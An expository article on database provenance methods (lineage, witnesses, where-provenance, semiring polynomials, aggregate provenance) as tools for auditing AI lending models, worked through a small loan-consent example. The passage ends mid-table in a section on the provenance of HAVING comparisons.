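# Database provenance as a basis for auditing AI models

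## What an auditor wants to trace, and the terms needed

Data provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from and the steps that produced it. In the art trade, provenance means the ownership history of a work. Database researchers adopted the term in the late 1990s, as Glavic recounts in *Data Provenance* (2021), and have since developed precise methods for showing which stored records contributed to the answer to a query. They use provenance to find errors, decide how far to trust a result, and reconstruct what an intruder or a dishonest employee did to a database. Auditors of AI models would similarly like to trace an output of a deployed model back to the training data, code and later adjustments that produced it. Database methods work well for some parts of that path but barely cover others.

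### A refused loan

When a lender's model turns down an applicant, an auditor wants to know which data and which code produced the refusal. In the United States, the applicant has a right to much less. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on refusal notices, a lender must give the principal reasons for a refusal, and these must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. An accurate notice can therefore give the auditor no information about the training data.

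Lenders sometimes struggle to provide even this much. In July 2025, Earnest Operations, a student loan company, settled a case that partly concerned its lending models (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The Office alleged in the settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, that Earnest used a model to generate the reasons for refusals, and that when this model failed to give a specific reason, an employee with no view into the underwriting model had to work out why it had declined the application. The Office also alleged that Earnest designed one of its models, in part or in whole, to replicate earlier lending decisions that the Office considered arbitrary. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted nothing.

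The records Earnest agreed to keep matter more for provenance. At least once a year, Earnest must list the algorithms and data it used to train each underwriting model, the parameters of each model in active use, and the dates of that use. It must also keep the inputs and the model's prediction for every application. With such an inventory, an auditor could match a refusal to a model, and the model to its training data. But the auditor still couldn't tell whether the inventory is accurate, or whether the application would still have been refused without the old decisions in that data.

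### Derivation, contribution, influence, integrity

"Which data and code produced this?" runs together four questions that need different evidence.

*Derivation* concerns what went into an output. Glavic splits it into data dependencies (which inputs the output came from) and transformation dependencies (which code it came through). For models, *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) similarly separates data provenance, the history of a dataset, from model provenance, which covers a model's versions, parameters, code and software environment.

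An auditor also has to establish which model gave the answer. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chat assistant steers a customer to an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers need to know which version of the assistant was live that day, what settings it used and who approved it. In many organizations, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

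The *derivation* of Olmo 3 Instruct, an open language model, includes at least 409 upstream artifacts, some of them eight steps back, according to *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026). The true number may be higher because the count can't include undocumented inputs.

*Contribution* concerns how the inputs combined to produce a result. A list of two input records doesn't show whether the result needs both or whether either alone is enough, so an auditor can't tell from the list whether deleting one record would remove the result. Database theory is strongest on this question. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) surveys the main ways to describe contribution, from a set of contributing rows to an algebraic expression for the whole derivation.

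An input's *influence* is what would change without it. Glavic gives a loan example in which influence differs from derivation. A classifier rescales the figures and scores each application as −0.2 × loan amount + 0.6 × assets − 0.3 × criminal record, and the bank refuses anyone with a negative score. An applicant named Peter scores about −0.32, nearly all of it from a criminal record. Without the record, Peter would still score about −0.02 and be refused. A list of dependencies would include all three inputs but would not show that removing the criminal record leaves the decision unchanged.

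The influence of training data is harder to observe than that of the applicant's own details in that example, since the direct way to see it is to retrain the model without the data. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) had a full record of how they generated each of 5,000 artificial training tasks, but they still had to remove tasks and retrain to find out which mattered. Their influence estimates were only modestly better than chance at identifying the tasks whose recorded origin matched the behavior under study, scoring 0.55 to 0.62 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. So even a complete record of the data's derivation is a poor guide to its influence.

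*Integrity* is whether the record is true. A lender under investigation usually keeps the records that could show it at fault, so an auditor can't take them on trust. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, sensibly recommends that the lender be able to demonstrate that the datasets, code and model it approved during validation are the ones it put into service. Logs that expose later edits help with that, but they can't correct an entry that was false when someone wrote it. They also don't establish influence. Ojewale and colleagues, who propose such logs for language models, concede that a verified sequence of events doesn't show that one event caused another.

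Existing software is split along similar lines. According to *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026), classical database provenance systems track only rows and relational operations, tools for machine-learning pipelines track files and preprocessing but give no influence scores, and influence tools have no connection to lineage (the set of all inputs that contributed to a result). *AuditWeave* (2026) objects that lineage systems generally follow datasets and models, whereas a reviewer starts from a single conclusion and wants to reconstruct how it was reached.

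### Tables, queries and a training set of three

A relational database stores data in tables. Each row describes one thing, such as an applicant, and each column holds one attribute. A lender with little enough data to check by hand might have these three tables.

Applicants, where x is a single number from the application form (think of it as the count of loans already open):

| Label | name | x |
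|---|---|---|
| a1 | Ana | 1 |
| a2 | Ben | 2 |
| a3 | Cho | 2 |
| a4 | Dov | 1 |

Outcomes of past loans, where y is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted:

| Label | name | y |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Ana | 1 |
| o2 | Ben | 0 |
| o3 | Cho | 1 |
| o4 | Dov | 1 |

Consents to the use of personal data for training:

| Label | name | form |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | Ana | web |
| c2 | Ben | web |
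| c3 | Ben | branch |
| c4 | Cho | web |

Ben consented twice, once on the website and once at a branch, and Dov never consented. The labels in the left-hand column are provenance tokens. Each token identifies a single input row, and a system that tracks provenance carries the tokens through a computation. The query below does not use them.

A query computes a new table from existing ones, and most queries consist of a few basic operations. *Selection* keeps the rows that meet a condition, for example x = 2. *Projection* keeps only some of the columns. A *join* combines rows from different tables that have a matching value, here the name. *Union* stacks two tables with the same columns, as the lender would to merge separate lists of web and branch consents. *Aggregation* reduces a group of rows to one value, such as a count or an average.

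The lender wants to train only on people who have both a recorded outcome and a consent, so it writes this in SQL, the standard query language:

```sql
CREATE VIEW training_set AS
SELECT DISTINCT a.name, a.x, o.y
FROM applicants a
JOIN outcomes o ON o.name = a.name
JOIN consents c ON c.name = a.name;
```

In principle, the join forms every combination of one row from each table, 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 in all, and keeps those in which all three names match. Four remain: one for Ana, one for Cho and two for Ben, who has two consents. Dov is not in any of them. Projection then keeps only name, x and y, which makes Ben's two rows identical, and the keyword DISTINCT merges them.

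| name | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 0 |
| Cho | 2 | 1 |

Without DISTINCT, Ben's default would enter the training set twice, and the average outcome for people with x = 2 would be one third instead of one half. The auditor therefore has to ask about code as well as data.

The first line makes the query a *view*, a named query that people can use "like an ordinary table" (*Views*, in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database system). The database reruns an ordinary view's query each time someone uses the view. This is convenient in daily work but can mislead an auditor. If Ben withdraws both consents in June, the view immediately stops including him, but a model that the lender trained in May keeps whatever it learned from his row. An auditor who opens the view in July sees a training set of two people, not the one the lender used.

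Now suppose the lender scores new applicants with nothing more than another query, the average of y for each value of x in the training set:

```sql
SELECT x, AVG(y) FROM training_set GROUP BY x;
```

The score is 1 for x = 1 and 0.5 for x = 2. If the lender requires at least 0.6, it refuses a new applicant with x = 2, and the auditor can trace much of the basis for that refusal. The 0.5 derives from the training rows of Ben and Cho; Ana's row went into the average for x = 1. Ben's row needed a2, o2 and either consent (c2 or c3), so deleting c2 alone changes nothing. Deleting o2, the record of Ben's default, raises the score to 1, and the applicant gets the loan. Deleting o3 instead lowers the score to 0. Integrity is harder to check, even in an example this small. Someone at the lender could have added c2 and c3 just before the audit, and the auditor couldn't tell from the three tables.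 Without a genuine consent, Ben's default should never have counted against anybody.

### From a query to a trained model

Real lenders rarely rely on averages alone. A trained model is a formula with adjustable numbers called *weights*, from a handful in a simple credit score to billions in a large language model. Training starts with some initial weights and a small group of examples from the training set, called a *batch*. The model predicts y for each example, and the *loss* measures how far the predictions are from the recorded outcomes. For each weight, the *gradient* of the loss gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The training program shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch, starting from the new weights. Nautiyal points out that the program computes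 a separate gradient for each example along the way and then discards it.

Developers save a copy of a model's weights from time to time during training, and each copy is called a *checkpoint*. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses an unusually dense set of 37 checkpoints from the early training of the open model OLMo-2 1B, saved every thousand steps. The model processed about 76 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) over those 36,000 steps, so even these checkpoints are about two billion tokens apart.

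*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialized dataset. The bank in Ojewale and colleagues' scenario buys a base model from a provider and fine-tunes it on its own customer service transcripts and mortgage policies. The derivation of the bank's assistant therefore includes everything that went into the base model, and another company holds most of the records of that.

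Training mixes every example into every weight, and *DebugLM* (2026) notes that the explicit link back to the data is lost once the data is in the weights. An accurate record of derivation can therefore list everything that went into the lender's model without showing which rows made the difference to a particular refusal.

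## Lineage and why-provenance: which input rows account for a result

The lender's pipeline is an ordinary query up to the point where it produces the training set. Database researchers have more than one exact definition of what it means for an input row to account for a row in a query's result, and these definitions give different answers even for Ben.

### Lineage

*Tracing the lineage of view data in a warehousing environment* (Cui, Widom and Wiener, 2000) gives one of the first formal definitions of lineage. The paper is about data warehouses, central databases that a company fills with views computed from several source systems. An analyst who sees an odd entry in such a view wants to find the source rows that produced it.

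The definition starts from a single operation on one or more tables. The *lineage* of a result row t consists of a subset of each table, such that:

1. The operation, applied to these subsets, returns t and nothing else.
2. Every row in the subsets contributes. That is, if the row stands alone for its table while the other subsets stay whole, the operation still returns something.
3. The subsets are as large as conditions 1 and 2 allow.

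Condition 2 keeps out bystanders. Cui and Widom, in *Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses*, give the example of a selection. A row that fails the selection's test adds nothing to the output, so condition 1 alone would let it in. Condition 3 makes sure that no contributing row goes missing. Cheney and colleagues list what the definition gives for each basic operation:

| Operation | Lineage of a result row t |
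|---|---|
| Selection | t itself, in the input table |
| Projection | every input row that turns into t when the other columns go |
| Join | the row from each table that went into t |
| Union | every copy of t, in whichever table |
| Aggregation | every row in t's group |
| Difference (rows of one table that are not in a second) | t in the first table, plus the entire second table |

The entry for difference looks wrong at first sight, and it does cause trouble, as the opt-out example below shows.

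For a longer query, the auditor applies these rules backwards, one operation at a time. A projection produced Ben's training row (Ben, 2, 0) by merging two joined rows. The join rule traces the row with the web consent to a2, o2 and c2, and the row with the branch consent to a2, o2 and c3, so the lineage of Ben's training row is {a2, o2, c2, c3}. The score of 0.5 for x = 2 is an average over Ben's and Cho's training rows, so its lineage contains those four rows plus a3, o3 and c4, a total of seven of the lender's twelve input rows.

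Lineage can be much narrower than a search for records that look relevant. Cui and Widom use a view of "promising" industries, those with at least one stock that trades above its average purchase price and below 40 times earnings. In their sample data, the computer industry qualifies. Its lineage is four rows about a company with the ticker BBB, which record a price, an earnings figure and two purchases. The tables also include another computer company, CCC, but it doesn't meet the view's conditions, so its rows are not in the lineage. A search of the tables for "computer" would have found both companies.

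An auditor can also partly check a claimed lineage by running the query on the lineage alone. Cheney and colleagues prove that this returns the result row for queries without difference or aggregation. Given only a2, o2, c2 and c3, the lender's query returns (Ben, 2, 0).

The four tokens don't show that the two consents are alternatives. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a deletion removes Ben from the training set. Glavic describes a test that works for some queries, such as a list of customers who have ordered something. You remove the deleted rows from the lineage, and if any row is left, the result stays. This test gives the wrong answer for Ben's row. If the lender deletes o2, three rows of the lineage are left, so the test would keep the result, but the join no longer finds an outcome for Ben and the training row is gone.

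### Witnesses and why-provenance

In *Why and Where* (2001), Buneman, Khanna and Tan separated the alternative sets of inputs that could each account for a result. Their definitions were for tree-shaped data, and Cheney and colleagues later restated them for tables.

A *witness* for a result row is any set of input rows that is enough by itself to put that row in the result. If t is a row in the result of query Q on database I, a witness for t is a subset J of I for which t ∈ Q(J). For Ben's training row, J must contain a2, o2 and at least one of c2 and c3, and it may contain any of the other eight rows. This gives 3 × 2⁸ = 768 witnesses among the 4,096 subsets of the lender's data, including the whole database. Nearly all of them contain rows that aren't needed to produce the result, and each unrelated row the lender adds doubles the number of witnesses.

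*Why-provenance* is a far shorter list called the *witness basis*. It follows the structure of the query:

- A row of an input table has one witness, itself. For a2 the basis is {{a2}}.
- Selection leaves the witnesses of a surviving row as they were.
- A join pairs each witness from one side with each witness from the other and merges every pair into one set.
- After a projection or a union, a result row has all the witnesses of all the rows that collapsed into it.

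For Ben, the join produces one row with the basis {{a2, o2, c2}} and another with {{a2, o2, c3}}. The projection collapses them, which leaves

{{a2, o2, c2}, {a2, o2, c3}}.

The union of the two sets is the lineage. Cheney and colleagues prove that this holds for every query built from selection, projection, join, renaming and union. The basis cannot in general be recovered from the lineage, because a flat set of four rows could have come from many different bases.

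They also prove that every witness contains at least one member of the basis. Conversely, any set of input rows that contains a member of the basis is a witness, because these queries are *monotone*, meaning that adding input rows never removes a result row. Two sets of three rows therefore represent all 768 witnesses.

A result row disappears exactly when the deletions remove at least one row from every set in its basis. If Ben withdraws only the web consent, {a2, o2, c3} is untouched and Ben's row stays. If Ben withdraws both consents, no set remains intact and the row disappears. Deleting a2 or o2 alone also removes it, because both are in every set, so only these two of the four rows in the lineage are necessary.

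Choosing what to delete is harder. Buneman, Khanna and Tan later showed, according to the survey, that finding the smallest set of input rows whose deletion removes a given result row is NP-hard when a query combines joins with projection or union, so no known method is fast on all large cases. The lender's query is of this kind, but its three tables are small enough to find the answer by inspection. The smallest deletion may also not be the appropriate one. Here it would be either a2, Ben's application, or o2, his loan record, but what Ben withdrew was his consent.

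### One name, two meanings

The terminology differs between papers. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) uses "why-provenance" for the set of all contributing input rows, which the later survey calls lineage.

The difference matters for what they go on to argue. They describe a query with two result rows that both have the "why-provenance" {r, s}. The query can derive one of these rows from r alone and the other from s alone. If r comes from a source that the user distrusts, the two results deserve different treatment, and Green and colleagues point out that why-provenance can't reveal this. That is true of the flat set. In the survey's sense of the word, however, the bases are {{r}, {r, s}} and {{s}, {r, s}}, which do tell the two results apart. (What the basis still lacks is how often the query uses each row, and Green and colleagues introduce polynomials to record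 that.)

The abstract of *Why and Where* may have encouraged the confusion by describing why-provenance as the source data that "had some influence on the existence of the data". This could easily be read as a flat set. A row can also count as an influence even if the result would be the same without it, as with the consent c2 in Ben's why-provenance.

### When two queries give the same result

Buneman, Khanna and Tan call their approach syntactic, and the witness basis does depend on how somebody happened to write the query. Cheney and colleagues show this with a table R of three rows, here labelled r1 = (1, 2), r2 = (1, 3) and r3 = (4, 2), and two queries. Q returns R as it stands. Q′ returns each row of R that has a partner in R with the same first value. Every row is its own partner, so Q and Q′ return the same rows whatever R contains. Their witness bases differ all the same:

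| Result row | Basis under Q | Basis under Q′ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | {{r1}} | {{r1}, {r1, r2}} |
| (1, 3) | {{r2}} | {{r2}, {r1, r2}} |
| (4, 2) | {{r3}} | {{r3}} |

Lineage has the same weakness. The lineage of (1, 2) is {r1} under Q and {r1, r2} under Q′. Cui and colleagues had proved that lineage stays the same when a query built from selections, projections and joins is rewritten, but only if each table appears once, and Q′ uses R twice.

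This could easily happen at the lender. Suppose a programmer leaves a redundant join in the training query:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT a.name, a.x, o.y
FROM applicants a
JOIN applicants b ON b.x = a.x
JOIN outcomes o ON o.name = a.name
JOIN consents c ON c.name = a.name;
```

The edit leaves the training set unchanged. But Ben and Cho both have x = 2, so Ben's basis now has four sets, the old two and the same two with a3 added. Cho's application is now in the lineage of Ben's training row. An auditor who compares the records before and after the edit might conclude that the lender had started mixing applicants' data.

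The auditor can fix this by keeping only *minimal witnesses*, which no longer produce the result if any row is removed. {a2, a3, o2, c2} is not minimal, because {a2, o2, c2} is already enough. Once the non-minimal sets are removed, both versions of the query have the same two sets left. Cheney and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The minimal sets in the witness basis are exactly the minimal witnesses, which depend only on what the query returns, so equivalent queries always share them.

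Minimal witnesses are therefore better evidence of what a training row depends on, but worse evidence of what the code did. They are also the only fair way to compare records made with different versions of the code. If Cho complains that the lender used Cho's application to assemble other people's records, the redundant join is relevant, but the minimal witnesses of Ben's row don't show it. Nobody can reconstruct the lineage from minimal witnesses either. An auditor should get the text of the query that actually ran and the full basis, then minimize the basis afterwards.

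All of this assumes that the query removes duplicates. Glavic (2024) warns in the course slides *Provenance Models* that minimizing can give incorrect results when tables keep duplicates. If the lender's query left out DISTINCT, Ben's default would count twice. Withdrawing one consent would then change the average for x = 2, but the minimal witnesses would show only that Ben is still there.

### Where a value came from

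Lineage and witnesses consist of whole rows. The *where-provenance* of a value in the result, also from Buneman, Khanna and Tan, is the set of input cells from which the query copied that value. A cell is one column of one row in one table.

The 0 in Ben's training row records the default. Its where-provenance is a single cell, column y of row o2, while the why-provenance of the row that holds it is still {{a2, o2, c2}, {a2, o2, c3}}. An auditor who suspects that a clerk typed the wrong outcome needs only the cell. The cell doesn't help an auditor who suspects that the lender had no right to use the record, because the query used the consents table to determine whether the 0 got into the training set but copied no values from that table.

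Cheney and colleagues prove that every cell in the where-provenance belongs to a row in the lineage. Where-provenance can therefore narrow a search within the lineage, but it cannot add rows to that search.

Where-provenance is at least as sensitive to how a query is written as the witness basis. The name "Ben" in the training row comes from a2 because the query says `a.name`. If the programmer had written `o.name`, the training set would be identical, but the name would come from o2. The survey describes an annotation system, DBNotes, that can avoid this by collecting every cell from which some equivalent query would have copied the value. But in the survey's example with the table R, the 2 in (1, 2) then traces to r3 as well as r1, merely because r3 also contains a 2 in that column. By the same logic, Ben's x = 2 would trace to Cho's application too. The result is stable, but for an audit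 that stability doesn't seem worth the extra sources.

Calculated values also have no where-provenance, because they are not copied from any input cell. This is true of the score of 0.5 and of any weight that a training program computes.

### Results that depend on absent rows

Everything so far has worked best for monotone queries, but many real rules, such as opt-outs, are not monotone. Suppose the lender stops asking for consent and instead trains on everyone who has a recorded outcome and is not in a table of objections. Dov's objection is row n1 of that table. The query subtracts the names in the objections table from the names in the outcomes table and returns Ana, Ben and Cho.

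By the rule for difference, the lineage of Ben's result is o2 and n1, even though n1 is Dov's objection and has nothing to do with Ben. Subtracting Dov from Ben leaves Ben, so n1 meets conditions 1 and 2, and condition 3 then includes every row that meets them. If ten thousand objections were on file, the lineage of every remaining person would include all of them. Trio, a database system for uncertain data that Cheney and colleagues also cover, instead leaves the subtracted table out altogether. Neither choice captures the relevant fact, that Ben has *not* objected, because no row records it and so there is no token to carry.

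Witnesses have a different problem. The query returns Dov when run on o4 alone but not when run on the full data, because the full data includes n1. So an auditor who finds a set of rows that produces a result can't infer that the full database also produces it, as they could if the query were monotone.

The problem gets worse when one difference is nested inside another. Glavic's slides use the pattern R − (S − T), which fits a lender that lets people withdraw their objections, where R holds the outcomes, S the objections and T the withdrawals. Suppose Ben is the only person who ever objected, and later withdrew the objection. S − T is then empty, so nothing is subtracted from R and Ben is in the training set. If someone deletes the record of the withdrawal, the objection counts again and Ben drops out, so Ben's place in the training set depends on that record.

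Yet neither the why-provenance nor the lineage of Ben's result includes the record. The only minimal witness is {o2}, since o2 alone is enough when there are no objections to subtract. The lineage is also {o2}, because the inner difference is empty and the lineage rules have nothing to trace there. For monotone queries, a row that is in no minimal witness can be deleted without changing the result. An auditor who applied that rule to this query would approve deleting the one record that keeps Ben in the result.

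Averages cause the same difficulty. Deleting o2 from the original data changes the score from 0.5 to 1, so removing input produces a new result row. Cheney and colleagues wrote in 2009 that it was not obvious how to extend why-provenance to negation and aggregation while keeping the theorems that make it useful. Glavic's 2021 monograph devotes a long section to negation and missing answers. An auditor should check the query for `EXCEPT`, `NOT IN` and `AVG` before relying on a list of witnesses.

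### Why Dov is missing

In the original data, which has consents and no objections, Dov has an application and a repaid loan but is not in the training set. Lineage and why-provenance both start from a row in the result, so neither can explain why Dov is missing.

Cheney and colleagues distinguish a row that is not in the result, which has *no* lineage, from a row that is in the result but does not depend on the input, which has an *empty* lineage. The second case occurs when someone has written the row into the query itself. It matters to an auditor because a training example with an empty lineage is one that a programmer typed in by hand.

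Because the query is monotone, Dov's lack of witnesses means that no subset of the existing data would have put Dov in the training set. It doesn't show what is missing, so the auditor has to go through the query step by step. Rows a4 and o4 match each other, but Dov drops out at the join with the consents table. Adding either (Dov, web) or (Dov, branch) to that table would bring Dov in. So would removing the consent requirement from the query, or changing the name in c3 from Ben to Dov, which would be the right correction if a branch clerk had filed the form under the wrong customer. Which of these counts as *the* reason for Dov's absence depends on which changes the auditor is prepared to consider, and nothing in the data determines that.

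The omission did no harm in Dov's case, because Dov repaid and the average for x = 1 is 1 either way. But if the lender had lost Cho's consent form, c4, the only training row with x = 2 would be Ben's, and the score would be 0. The lineage of that score would be a2, o2, c2 and c3, which are all accurate records, but none of them shows that Cho repaid a loan.

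## How-provenance: how the input rows were combined

Ben's witness basis, {{a2, o2, c2}, {a2, o2, c3}}, shows which rows are enough to put Ben in the training set. It doesn't show how many copies of Ben a query without DISTINCT would put there, and it is of little use for queries that add numbers up. In 2007, Green and colleagues replaced the sets of tokens with school algebra, producing *how-provenance*, which records how a query combined its inputs. Later work has extended it to sums, opt-outs and recursive queries, with varying success.

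### Adding and multiplying tokens

Every row carries an annotation, which for an input row is its own token. The query computes annotations for its result as it goes:

- A join multiplies the annotations of the rows it combines.
- A projection or union adds the annotations of rows that become identical.
- A selection multiplies a row's annotation by 1 if the row meets the condition and by 0 if it doesn't.

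A row with annotation 0 is absent from the table. For Ben, the join produces one row with a2·o2·c2 and another with a2·o2·c3. The projection merges them, which gives

a2·o2·c2 + a2·o2·c3 = a2·o2·(c2 + c3).

Ana's polynomial is a1·o1·c1 and Cho's is a3·o3·c4. Dov, who has no consent, gets 0.

Multiplication therefore stands for rows that the query used together, and addition for alternatives. In *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, Tannen (2017) compares a record that shows only which rows were used together to a log. Like lineage, such a log wouldn't show that Ben's two consents are alternatives.

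Green and colleagues illustrate the gain over lineage with a table of three rows:

| Token | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | a | b | c |
| r | d | b | e |
| s | f | g | e |

Their query joins a table with itself in two ways and takes the union of the results. In both joins, a row may pair with itself. The first join pairs rows that share a B value and returns A from one and C from the other. The second pairs rows that share a C value and returns A and C from one of them.

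The result (d, e) arises once from a match on B, where r pairs with itself (r²), and twice from matches on C, where r pairs with itself and with s (r² + rs). Its polynomial is therefore 2r² + rs. By the same reasoning, (f, e) gets 2s² + rs. These are the two results from the previous section with the same lineage, {r, s}. Setting the distrusted r to 0 removes (d, e) but leaves (f, e) with 2s². The polynomials can also be used to calculate how many copies of each result the query returns. If the table holds 5 copies of r and 1 of s, there are 2·5² + 5·1 = 55 copies of (d, e) and 2·1² + 5·1 = 7 of (f, e).

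### The laws behind the algebra

The annotations don't have to be polynomials. They can come from any *commutative semiring*, a set with two operations, + and ·, and two special elements, 0 and 1, that obey these laws:

- a + b = b + a, (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), and a + 0 = a
- a·b = b·a, (a·b)·c = a·(b·c), and a·1 = a
- a·(b + c) = a·b + a·c
- a·0 = 0

A database program rewrites a query before running it, for example by changing the order of the joins. Green and colleagues prove that the standard rewritings are valid for annotated tables exactly when the annotations form a commutative semiring, a structure with addition and multiplication that doesn't require subtraction or division. An auditor therefore doesn't need to know the order in which the database joined the lender's three tables, because the polynomial is the same for any order.

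The list leaves out a + a = a and a·a = a, which fail when tables can hold duplicates. This is why the redundant join from the previous section, which matched Ben's application with every application that had the same x, changes Ben's polynomial to a2·(a2 + a3)·o2·(c2 + c3). With every token set to 1, the polynomial now equals 4 instead of 2. Without DISTINCT, the edited query would therefore put Ben in the training set four times instead of twice.

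### Computing once, evaluating later

To evaluate a polynomial in some semiring, you replace each token with a value from that semiring and use its versions of + and ·. The *factorisation theorem* of Green and colleagues covers every query q built from selection, projection, join, union and renaming. If R is a table with annotations from a commutative semiring K, then

q(R) = Eval_v(q(R̄)),

where R̄ is the same table annotated with plain tokens, and v gives each token its value in K. Running the query on the values gives the same annotations as running it once on the tokens and substituting the values afterwards.

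The proof combines two facts about *homomorphisms*, which are maps that preserve sums, products, 0 and 1. First, any choice of values in K for the tokens extends to exactly one homomorphism from the polynomials to K. Second, applying a homomorphism before the query gives the same result as applying it after.

For an audit, this means that the lender can store the polynomials when it builds the training set, and an auditor can use them years later to answer questions that nobody had in mind at the time. The auditor doesn't have to rerun the query on tables that have since changed, or see the personal data behind the tokens. Ben's polynomial answers at least three such questions:

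| Question | + | · | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does Ben stay if the web consent goes? | or | and | c2 false, the rest true | true |
| How many copies of Ben are there without DISTINCT? | plus | times | all 1 | 2 |
| What clearance does it take to see Ben's row? | the lower level | the higher level | c3 secret, the rest confidential | confidential |

To model a deletion, the auditor can also set the deleted row's token to 0 and leave the other tokens unchanged. If c2 = 0, Ben's polynomial becomes a2·o2·c3, which is the correct provenance for the reduced data. If c3 is also 0, or if o2 alone is 0, the polynomial becomes 0 and Ben is no longer in the result.

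Checking what a deletion would remove is also a good test of whether a polynomial is correct. In a travel example, Cheney and colleagues give the row for the agency BayTours the token t1 and the row for its competitor HarborCruz the token t2. They print the polynomials for two of HarborCruz's tours as t1·t7 and t1·t8, which would imply that deleting the BayTours row removes its competitor's tours. The join needs HarborCruz's own row, so the polynomials should be t2·t7 and t2·t8.

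The access levels are public, confidential, secret and top secret, in increasing order, followed by 0, which *Provenance, Semirings, and K-Relations* (Suciu, 2026) calls "No Such Thing". Seeing a joined row requires clearance for all of its parts, so multiplication takes the higher level. If a row can be derived in more than one way, clearance for the least restricted derivation is enough, so addition takes the lower level. If Ben withdraws the web consent, only the secret branch form is left, and the clearance needed to see Ben's training row rises from confidential to secret.

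The count of 2 depends on merging duplicate rows, which SQL databases don't do unless told to. *ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025), a system that adds provenance to PostgreSQL, follows the same practice. It would keep two rows for Ben, annotated a2·o2·c2 and a2·o2·c3, and add the annotations only if the query used DISTINCT. An auditor who read only one of those rows would miss the other consent.

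Substituting probabilities directly into the polynomial can give impossible results. If an auditor is 90% sure that each of Ben's consents is genuine and has no doubts about a2 and o2, the polynomial gives 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, which is not a probability. *Provenance and Probabilities in Relational Databases* (Senellart, 2017) instead treats the provenance as a yes-or-no condition and adds up the probabilities of all the cases in which it holds. Ben belongs in the training set unless neither consent is genuine, so the probability that he belongs is 1 − 0.1·0.1 = 0.99. This assumes that the two doubts are independent, which is wrong if one clerk could have forged both forms.

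### Getting the older models back

The polynomial also contains lineage and why-provenance, and Tannen arranges them in a hierarchy according to how much each one discards. Starting from the polynomial 2x²y + xy + 5y² + xz:

| What you discard | What is left | Name |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2x²y + xy + 5y² + xz | how-provenance |
| coefficients and exponents | xy + y + xz | why-provenance |
| coefficients, exponents and any term that contains another term | y + xz | minimal witnesses |
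| coefficients, exponents and the grouping into terms | x, y, z | lineage |

In this way, Ben's polynomial with the redundant join gives the four-set witness basis of the previous section. Lineage and the minimal witnesses are separate reductions of that basis, and only the lineage keeps a3. A lender that stores polynomials can therefore derive any of these records from them on request, but not where-provenance. Senellart points out that no semiring can produce where-provenance, partly because it belongs to single values instead of whole rows.

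### Sums and averages

An aggregate such as a sum is a new value, and annotations on rows can't describe it. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen prove this in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) with a table of two rows, where one holds 10 and has token x, and the other holds 20 and has token y. The maximum is 10 if only x is present and 20 if both are. The annotation of the answer 10 would have to be true when only x is present and become false when y is added. A polynomial without a minus sign can't do that, because adding rows never makes it false.

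With negation, you could list every possible answer together with the condition under which it is correct. For a sum, however, each additional row can double the list. Amsterdamer and colleagues instead attach the tokens to the values. The sum of three salaries becomes

r1⊗20 + r2⊗10 + r3⊗30,

where k⊗m means roughly "the value m, counted k times". The expression grows only in proportion to the number of rows. Its main rules are:

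- (k + k′)⊗m = k⊗m + k′⊗m
- k⊗(m + m′) = k⊗m + k⊗m′
- 0⊗m = 0 and k⊗0 = 0

If the table has one copy of r1, none of r2 and two of r3, the expression becomes 1⊗20 + 2⊗30 = 1⊗80, so the sum is 80. Deleting r1 as well reduces the sum to 60.

The lender's score for x = 2 is an average, which requires two sums: the total of y and the number of rows. B denotes the annotation of Ben's training row, where y is 0, and C denotes the annotation of Cho's, where y is 1.

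total = B⊗0 + C⊗1 = C⊗1

number = B⊗1 + C⊗1

The last rule removes Ben's default from the total. An auditor who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that Ben had no part in the score. Ben's row lowers the score by increasing the number of rows.

| Change | B | C | Total | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| delete Ben's outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
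| delete Cho's outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| leave out DISTINCT | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |

B is δ(a2·o2·(c2 + c3)), where δ turns any positive count into 1 and leaves 0 alone. Amsterdamer and colleagues add this operation for GROUP BY, which returns one row per group however many rows the group has. DISTINCT needs it too, because it is the same as grouping by every column. Without δ, B would evaluate to 2, which is correct only if the query leaves out DISTINCT.

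Sums also need annotations that record how many times a value occurs. If the only annotations are true and false, then true⊗4 = true⊗2 + true⊗2 = (true or true)⊗2 = true⊗2, so sums of 4 and 2 become indistinguishable. Maximums and minimums don't have this problem, since repeating a value doesn't change them.

### From a score to a refusal

The lender refuses applicants whose score is below 0.6, so the auditor also needs the provenance of a comparison. Amsterdamer and colleagues keep the comparison as an unevaluated symbol until someone supplies actual counts. Sen, Karmakar and colleagues (2026) give it a value in *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus*. HAVING is the SQL clause for conditions on a group's sum, count or average. For every non-empty selection of the group's rows that satisfies the comparison, they record the condition that exactly those rows are present. The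 sum of these conditions is the comparison's provenance.

For x = 2 there are three selections:

| Rows present | Average | Refuse? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
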